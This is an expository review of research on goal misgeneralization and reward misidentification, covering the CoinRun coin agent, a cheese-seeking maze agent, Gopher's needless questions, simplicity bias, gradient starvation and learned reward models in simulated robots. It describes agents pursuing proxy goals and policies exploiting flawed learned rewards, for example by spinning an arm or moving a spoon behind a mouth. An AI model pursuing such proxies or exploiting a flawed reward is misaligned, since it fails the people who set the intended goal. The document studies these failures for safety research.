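A level that gives the agent no reason to prefer the intended goal over a proxy can't correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

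In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The condition allows policies that succeed at the intended goal but fail at the proxy, because the worry is about agents that pursue the proxy.

The same paper proves that ordinary training can produce a proxy goal. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels, so even if it gets nothing on the distinguishing ones, its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it may well stop at this agent.

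Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three games to see where the threshold lies in practice. They used ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix rather than seeking out those where the agent does badly. In their versions of the corner maze and of Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

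The share of examples needed varies across these experiments. In CoinRun, 2% made a large difference, whereas 5% left large errors on Waterbirds. The placement of the examples also matters. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. This may be easier to learn than finding the cheese in a maze, because a CoinRun agent has to move right to reach the coin anyway and mainly has to learn not to jump over it. In a maze, the cheese can be down a completely different path.

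### Two proxies in one agent

PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position, and PPO uses these estimates to determine whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic both use the output of the same convolutional network.

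The researchers first tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and compared the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value the end of the level instead.

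They then made the wall at the end permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower after the agent had passed through, but the agent kept moving right. The actor behaved as if the goal were to move right, while the critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, so the two had learned different proxies from the same levels and the same reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

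The agent's behavior at the permeable wall counts against the usual summary that its goal is to reach the end of the level. Before this test, nothing distinguished that goal from a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way, because there had never been anything beyond the wall. The behavior fits both that habit, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call a shortcut policy, and a goal of getting as far right as possible.

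### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues' definition is an attempt to draw this kind of line, by asking whether a goal or a "device" with no objective better explains a path $\tau$. Each of the two probabilities it compares is a weighted average, over possible rewards $R$ or possible devices $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

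The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or device is before anyone sees the path.

The experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In the agent model, every accessible square was equally plausible as the goal, and the agent headed for its goal with some random moves mixed in. In the device model, each device could observe only what was in the next square in the direction it had last moved (a wall, for example) and had a fixed response to each possibility. The table gives the results for four kinds of path. The first two columns of numbers are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

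| Path | As an agent, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | As a device, $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal and start moved, policy reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method groups the second path with the successful ones and separates it from the third, which is a capability failure. Direct routes are easy to explain as movement toward a destination, and a rule that responds only to the next square rarely produces them. Wandering is hard to explain either way, but slightly easier to explain as the behavior of a device.

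The table is a check on the definition, not evidence about trained agents, because the researchers generated the paths to resemble the behaviours in question, using simple procedures such as taking the shortest route to the old goal. Nobody appears to have made the same calculation for the coin agent, whose environment is much more complex. It is also generally hard to choose sensible weights for all the rewards an agent might be pursuing.

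The definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward, either. The coin agent's reward is low compared with that of an agent that always gets the coin, but Armstrong and colleagues' version still collected more than half of the coins. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead propose a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the coin agent does no harm because it can't score below zero, but the agent that followed a misleading partner does because its reward was negative.

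### Capable of one thing, doing another

Shah and colleagues' definition instead depends on whether the system would do the intended task well in the new setting after a little tuning (little relative to learning the task from scratch). They illustrate this with a program that learns to book flights for Alice. It scores each flight by cost, number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In the training examples, she always picks the one nonstop flight. The program happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which lead to the same choices. Later, it books the flight she would like least, because it gives higher scores to expensive flights and night flights. The program is still capable of the intended task, since changing two numbers would fix it. It isn't capable of a task that needs information it doesn't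 have, such as choosing by airline.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended task, which matters for the coin agent. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the network doesn't represent the coin, someone could argue that the agent is unable to pursue it, and that its failure is one of capability. The best evidence against that argument comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who trained an agent for a further 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using a reward that their own algorithm had inferred. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent needed 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many, so the extra training probably counts as a little tuning. But the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

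### Enough information, wrong preference

In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the agents had enough information in training to rule out the proxy, since shields never earned them any reward, but they still collected too many once the monsters were gone. The likely reason is that overvaluing shields lost them very little reward in 25-step episodes. Lack of practice isn't a good explanation, because the researchers trained each agent for at least three billion steps, until its performance had levelled off. The agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training episodes, from valuing shields only when there are monsters to always valuing them, and place these agents somewhere in the middle.

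The agent partly causes the shift in this game by destroying the monsters. The same is true of another game in the same paper, in which the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down and never stops learning. There is room for ten trees, and the probability that a new one appears at each step falls from about 0.29 with nine standing to 0.09 with one and one in a million with none, so the best long-term policy is to leave most of the trees standing.

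At first the agent was too clumsy for this to matter, and any improvement at chopping earned it more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, it never recovered. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" had both fitted the agent's experience until then. It is a weaker example than the others because the agent had not yet experienced scarcity, and it did correct itself when trees could grow back.

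### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues' example of an agent that follows a misleading partner came from another team, which had trained the agent to learn by watching others. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres.

The agent could observe its own penalties, but its partners in training had always been right, so it had presumably rarely or never been penalised for following one. Its design may also have contributed. Its designers did not reward it for following, but they did train it to predict where the partner was, which would have made the partner's position especially easy to use. As with the coin, the intended rule and the proxy agreed throughout training, and the proxy relied on something the network was already good at detecting.

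### "What's 6?"

The last of these examples involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of simple sums, each containing exactly two unknown letters. In each example, the computer asks the user for the value of each letter and then gives the answer. The researchers then tested Gopher on sums with zero to three unknown letters.

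With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked the right number of questions, so it hadn't just learned to ask twice. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask an unnecessary question first, such as "What's 6?", and gave the answer only after the user had replied. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The ten examples fit this rule as well as they fit the intended one. But the prompt also included a statement that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values, which should have ruled out the unnecessary question.

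This case satisfies Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model can plainly do the sum. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't obviously apply, since there is no reward and no path through an environment. The case is also less persuasive than that of the coin agent, which gets past enemies and pits it has never met before on its way to the wrong place. Gopher has no obstacles to overcome before asking its question, so "it is trying to ask a question" and "it continues the pattern in the examples" predict the same output.

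## Which feature wins: the same biases in classifiers and agents

A waterbird classifier that relies on the background and a coin agent that runs to the end of the level fail in similar ways, but not necessarily for the same reason. In step two of the proposed mechanism, the learner's inductive bias favours the easier rule. If classifiers and agents share that bias, the same kinds of feature should be easy for both, and both should rely on them.

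### Simple features

Testing this requires a definition of "easy" that doesn't depend on what the network learned. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposed one. (This is not the Rohin Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the simplest boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. One piece is enough if every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example a value below it, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale.

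In one of their datasets, each example had 50 numerical features, one simple and 49 banded, and any one of them was enough to classify every example correctly. After training a network, the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values between examples, so that they no longer carried information about the label. The network's performance fell to chance. Shuffling the other 49 features instead didn't change its performance. A network trained on pictures of a digit above a car or a truck likewise relied on the digit alone.

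Networks still relied on the simple feature when the researchers added enough noise that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, even though the banded features still allowed 100%. The spurious and core features in the earlier table also had accuracies of 95% and 100%, so a five-point advantage for the intended rule may not be enough to get a network to learn it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous definition of a feature and established the simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

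A network may have learned a feature even if its predictions don't depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when they retrained the last layer on similar images.

### How one feature crowds out another

Gradient starvation may explain this behaviour. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would affect the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the most frequent features leave little gradient for learning rarer ones.

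A classifier with two features is enough to show how this works. Let the right answer $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the features be $x_1 = 2y$ and $x_2 = y$. Both always indicate the right answer, but the first is twice as strong. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The probability $p$ that it gives to the right answer is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = 2w_1 + w_2$$

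With the usual penalty, $-\log p$, each step of training increases the weights in proportion to

$$\text{change in } w_1 \propto 2(1-p), \qquad \text{change in } w_2 \propto 1-p$$

Both weights start at zero, so $p$ starts at 0.5. By the time $p$ reaches 0.99, the factor $1-p$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and learning has slowed fifty-fold for both features. Most of the rise in $p$ came from the strong feature. Its weight is twice as large and multiplies a number twice as large, so it contributes four times as much to $m$ as the weak feature does. At $p = 0.99$, $m$ is about 4.6, with about 3.7 from the strong feature and 0.9 from the weak one.

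If the strong feature later reverses, $m$ drops to about −2.8 and the classifier gives the right answer a probability of only 6%. If the weak feature had been the only one available, it would have contributed the whole 4.6 after training to the same confidence. The weak feature always predicted the right answer, but the classifier's training errors had nearly vanished before it learned to rely on that feature.

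Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In words, making one feature stronger reduces how much the network learns about the other. In the example above, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 3 cuts the second's share of $m$ from a fifth to a tenth. They prove that starvation occurs in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength are coupled in a particular way, so that learning one affects the other.

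They also tested the explanation by adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. On the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training and mostly reverses in the test, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank images with only the reversed colour, the same as an ordinary network. But it was much less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty.

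Gradient starvation may also help explain why agents learn proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues suggested that an agent may learn a proxy because it attains the proxy more often than the intended goal. The closest result for classifiers is the 2018 one about frequent features, although how often a feature appears is not the same as how often an agent succeeds.

### Reliable features and available ones

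In this theory, a feature's "strength" mixes how reliably it indicates the answer with how easily a network can extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called these properties predictivity and availability and varied them separately.

A program generated each example by spreading two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, across 100 inputs. A feature's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label. The researchers fixed it at 0.9 for the core feature and usually set it lower for the shortcut. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the inputs. They could also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network.

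Each network trained on 3,200 examples, and the researchers then tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they subtracted its reliance from the network's:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example when its predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times the core feature's. On this data, deeper networks had a stronger bias.

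Shortcut bias also depended on nonlinearity. A linear network can only add up weighted inputs, however many layers it has, whereas most networks apply a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the numbers between layers. Linear networks had relatively little shortcut bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The two-feature example above shows the bias even though it is linear, probably because its features always agree, so any division of the weight between them fits the data. Hermann and colleagues' features often disagree, which leaves one best linear rule for training to find.

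Their theory gives the same contrast for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Linear networks have no availability bias. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the direction of the bias is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

Here $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. A positive result means the network is more sensitive to the more available feature. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu$ values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, which could be tiny near that threshold. The proof also relies on several approximations, including one for the ReLU network.

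A feature in an image can be more available because it takes up more space. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was large enough, the network relied more on its colour, even though the square's colour was more reliable.

They found the same thing with Waterbirds, where the background usually covers more of the image than the bird. Even when the bird indicated the label in 99% of training images, networks were more sensitive to the background than the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on mismatched images. Alavi's model suggests that some reliance on the background may be reasonable given the training evidence, but these networks relied on it more than that evidence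 justified.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The coin and the end of the level differ in too many ways for a clean comparison with these experiments. Langosco and colleagues ran a simpler test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to follow either the colour or the shape. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there.

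*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a more awkward explanation for this result than the apparent one, that the more available feature won. Colour is more available because it is directly present in the pixels, whereas a network has to work out shape from how they are arranged.

They first noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. This made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, but the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the preference.

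The rest of it seems to come from how computers store colour. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and nothing in training favours any of these. A red line is bright in the red channel only. An agent that relies on green can detect the yellow gem easily but not the red line, so it goes to the gem.

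To check this, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The textured backgrounds probably made some color channels more useful than others, since red and green lines gave more similar results against plain black.

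With black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Much of the variation remains unexplained, though, and one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

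This is another example of underspecification, like D'Amour and colleagues' identically trained classifiers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Ranking 24 objects

Brown and Young studied colour and shape on a larger scale. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids containing a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring), which made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then continued training copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more. They left out the blue goals as redundant, since blue occupies one channel just as red does. The first analysis covered these 108 agents. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of their training,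 bringing the total to 298.

For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects. They then put each agent in mazes with every possible pair, or 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each. Training had never required the first 108 agents to choose between objects, and the others had met at most two of these pairs, so they could all have behaved erratically. To find out whether their choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

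$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that gave $p$ in the two-feature example. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, averaged over all the agents and leaving out near ties. These agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even over objects that they had never met in training.

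Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could block learning about the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Presumably its preference for red already led it to the new goal fairly often, so training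 had less to correct. Brown and Young note that this resembles gradient starvation.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Langosco and colleagues tested one colour against one shape, and Brown and Young's red-diamond agent also favoured colour. A ranking averaged over many combinations need not hold for a particular pair.

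Yellow uses two colour channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line without relying on the channel in which a red line is bright. Brown and Young's red and blue each use one channel, which rules out this ambiguity.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also saw the objects at a much higher resolution. Each square of their maze was 16 pixels wide, compared with about two and a half in Langosco and colleagues' game, where the image was 64 pixels wide and the grid 25 squares wide. Shrinking an image that much can preserve colour better than shape. The preference for the gem persisted with the larger squares, so low resolution can't be the only cause, but it may have contributed. The two teams also used different convolutional networks.

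All this makes sense if availability determines which feature wins, because availability depends on the picture and the network as well as on whether the feature is a colour or a shape. A general ranking of features is therefore less useful for predicting what an agent or a classifier will learn. For example, Brown and Young cite earlier studies in which convolutional classifiers favoured shape over colour, but such networks often follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

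### A model of how goals form

Brown and Young also tried to predict the agents' preferences from their training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape other than "no object". These form a list $w$. A second list, $\phi$, records which features an object has. The object's value to the agent and the probability that the agent goes to it when nothing else is available are

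$$v = \phi \cdot Sw, \qquad P = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

The matrix $S$ contains the saliencies, which determine how strongly training on each feature affects behaviour. Through $S$, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. The researchers fitted a single $S$ to the choices of all the agents.

The model then simulates training, which increases $P$ for the goal. It also includes a small bonus, of weight $\tau$, for keeping the choice uncertain, so the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$ instead of growing for ever. If training on a single goal runs until this point, the result is

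$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value. The rest of the formula divides the correction among the goal's features according to their saliencies. Geometrically, all the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ lie on a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto that surface, which means it moves $w$ straight to the nearest point.

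Suppose $w$ starts at zero, colours have saliency 1 and shapes have saliency 2, with no effects between features. For a red cross, $S^T\phi$ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so its squared length is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Training sets the red entry of $w$ to 1/5 of the goal's value and the cross entry to 2/5. These entries are multiplied by the saliencies again when a new object is valued, so a red object of another shape gets $1 \times 1/5 = 0.2$ of the goal's value and a cross of another colour gets $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$.

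The two-feature classifier divided its score in the same proportions. In both cases, a feature that is twice as salient gets twice the weight change, and each unit of that weight has twice the effect. A second stage of training shows how the model produces persistence and blocking. The table gives the value of three objects as a share of the goal's value.

| Trained on | Red ring | Green cross | Green diamond |
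|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has 0.2 of the value it needs because it is red. Training on the cross only has to supply the other 0.8, and part of that goes to red. The value of crosses ends up at 0.64 instead of 0.80, while diamonds keep all the value they had. If the goals have no feature in common, training on the first doesn't affect how the second is learned. Brown and Young likewise found that the order of training often mattered for their agents when the goals shared a feature, and had no strong effect when they didn't.

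The fitted saliencies, which measure feature strength, also explain the exception for the red diamond. They are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. With these saliencies and zero starting weights, the formula attributes about two thirds of a red cross's value to the cross, but only about 44% of a red diamond's value to the diamond. This isn't independent evidence, since the researchers fitted the saliencies to data that included these agents.

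It is fairer to test the model on agents it wasn't fitted to. In cross-validation, its average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assigning the same probability to every outcome and 0.207 for a version that used only the last stage of training. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the preferences of those with two stages much better than chance. A version that left out the order of the stages had nearly the same cross-validation error, 0.155, so order explains only a small part of the variation overall.

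### How far the comparison goes

The model resembles the two-feature classifier partly because Brown and Young chose a model that adds up features and passes the total through the same function. Its success is still evidence that such a simple rule describes how these agents generalise. The waterbird classifier's scores were also close to a simple sum.

Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training and one random seed per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make the single seed a serious limitation for individual cases such as the red-diamond agent, because another seed might have given different preferences. It matters less for the averages, which combine many agents with related training. Brown and Young add that much longer training might reduce the influence of saliency and earlier goals.

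Choosing between colour and shape is also very close to classification, because the agent has to use one or the other to recognise which object is the goal. It is therefore not surprising that a network has similar biases when it does this for an agent. The coin agent's choice was between an object and a place, and the agent in Keys and Chests collected keys, which did help it earn reward. Simplicity and availability may explain those proxies too, but the colour and shape experiments don't test this.

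None of these studies trained the same network as both a classifier and an agent on the same objects. That would be a more direct test, and if the same features won in both across many seeds, it would be strong evidence of a shared bias. The present evidence supports a tendency for salient features to suppress others in both classifiers and agents, but not a fixed order of preference that holds across the two.

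### Inside the mouse's network

The maze-solving mouse that Mini and colleagues studied had partly learned both the proxy and the intended goal. Their other experiments help show what determines which goal wins.

The cheese's straight-line distance from the mouse helped predict whether the mouse would go to it, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. The two distances can differ, since cheese behind a wall can be close on the screen but a long walk away. The result suggests that the cheese influences the mouse more when it looks closer, much as the circle in Hermann and colleagues' pictures had more influence when it was larger.

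The researchers then tried to weaken each goal. They recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse was choosing its moves made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse similarly more likely to head for the cheese.

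They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered copy whose top-right point was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to, so they located the intended goal more convincingly than this proxy. Both vectors also worked when used together, which suggests that the network handles the two goals at least partly separately.

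The account is incomplete even for the cheese, because parts of the network other than the 11 cheese-tracking channels must also track it. The researchers tried to send the mouse to each square of a set of mazes, and measured success by the average probability of its moves along the direct route. Changing one of the channels gave 0.647 and changing all 11 gave 0.695, but moving the real cheese worked better.

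*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this kind of work to a language model agent. Irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected the agent's behaviour. Probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and planned sequences of moves. But being able to read a goal's location from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Mini and colleagues' evidence for the cheese is stronger here because changing the network's internal activity changed the mouse's direction.

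## Experiments on learned rewards: when the confusion is in the scoring

The coin and cheese agents trained on rewards that programmers had written correctly. For many tasks nobody can write such a reward, because people recognise a good answer or a gentle movement more easily than they can define one. For these tasks, developers often train a second network, the reward model, to score behaviour, and train the policy to earn high scores from it. But the reward model also learns from examples, so it can learn a shortcut before the policy has learned anything.

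### From comparisons to scores

The examples are usually comparisons. A person looks at two recordings of a robot, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links these choices to rewards:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the total reward over all the steps of recording $A$. If the reward model gives $B$ a total of 3 and $A$ a total of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person will choose $B$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, which is 0.13 if the person chose $B$ and 2.13 if they chose $A$. Training minimizes the total penalty. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability.

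The recorded pairs do not fully determine the reward, and training the policy to maximise its score can easily produce behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.

### Three simulated robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons but hid from the reward model and from the policy trained on the learned reward.

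The experiment used 324 recorded runs of an expert policy, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. Comparing every pair of runs gave 52,326 comparisons. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
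| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the reward model scored the bad policy above the competent one in all three tasks. This rules out failed policy training as the explanation, because a policy that had only missed the behaviour the reward model scores highest should have earned less of the learned reward than the competent policy. Tien and colleagues found the opposite in a fourth task, a running robot called Half Cheetah. With the most data, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816, so they blame policy training in that task.

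In Feeding, the reward model had learned to use a signed distance instead of an absolute one. Suppose the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth. Moving it to 2 cm reduces both the distance and the signed difference in position. If the spoon ends up 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 cm again, but the signed difference is −10 cm, so a model that rewards smaller values scores this above a perfect delivery at 0 cm. In most recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so few of the comparisons distinguished between the two measures. The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the head and sometimes behind it.

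This differs from the waterbird classifier's reliance on the background, because the reward model should use the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but it learned the wrong function of that position. The Reacher shortcut is more familiar. In the recordings, fast arm movement went with slightly higher reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model scored folding the arm below reaching the target, but it scored the folded, spinning arm much higher than both.

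More comparisons of the same kind helped in only one of the three tasks. The success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In Itch Scratching, it never rose above 1.3%.

### Distractors, noise and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and the labels. Distractors are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as the angles of the arm's joints. In Reacher, performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the shortcut there used a relevant feature.

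The policies also got much worse when the researchers added noise to the labels, for example by flipping a random 10% of them. But accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, and with two kinds of noise it was at least as high as with perfect labels. As with Wen and colleagues' cloned robots, better held-out performance didn't guarantee better behaviour. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

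Hiding the food from the reward model had the largest effect. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, possibly because of a larger reward network, which helped in Feeding.) A policy that also couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the policy didn't need that information. The reward model failed because it lacked a variable it needed, rather than because it learned a shortcut.

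### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

Both these robots and the coin agent behave in ways that look competent but are unwanted. The policies of Tien and colleagues' robots generalize well when judged on their training reward, but that reward is wrong because the reward model learned a shortcut. This is reward misspecification. The coin agent was trained with the right reward but scores badly on it once the coin has moved, which is goal misgeneralization.

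The same correlation can mislead either the reward model or the agent trained with it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a grid world in which an agent must cross a row of lava to reach a goal square, which is in the same place in 90% of the training environments. The reward model learns offline, meaning from a fixed set of recordings. If it learns to reward the usual place, the agent will go there and get a high score. Even if it correctly learns to reward the goal, an agent that practises mostly on levels with the goal in the usual place could still learn to go to that place, as the cheese-seeking mouse went to its corner.

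An observer who watched the agent walk past the goal couldn't tell which had happened, but the right fix depends on which it was. More varied practice levels would help an agent with a correct reward, but if the reward model rewards the place, they would just make the agent better at getting there.

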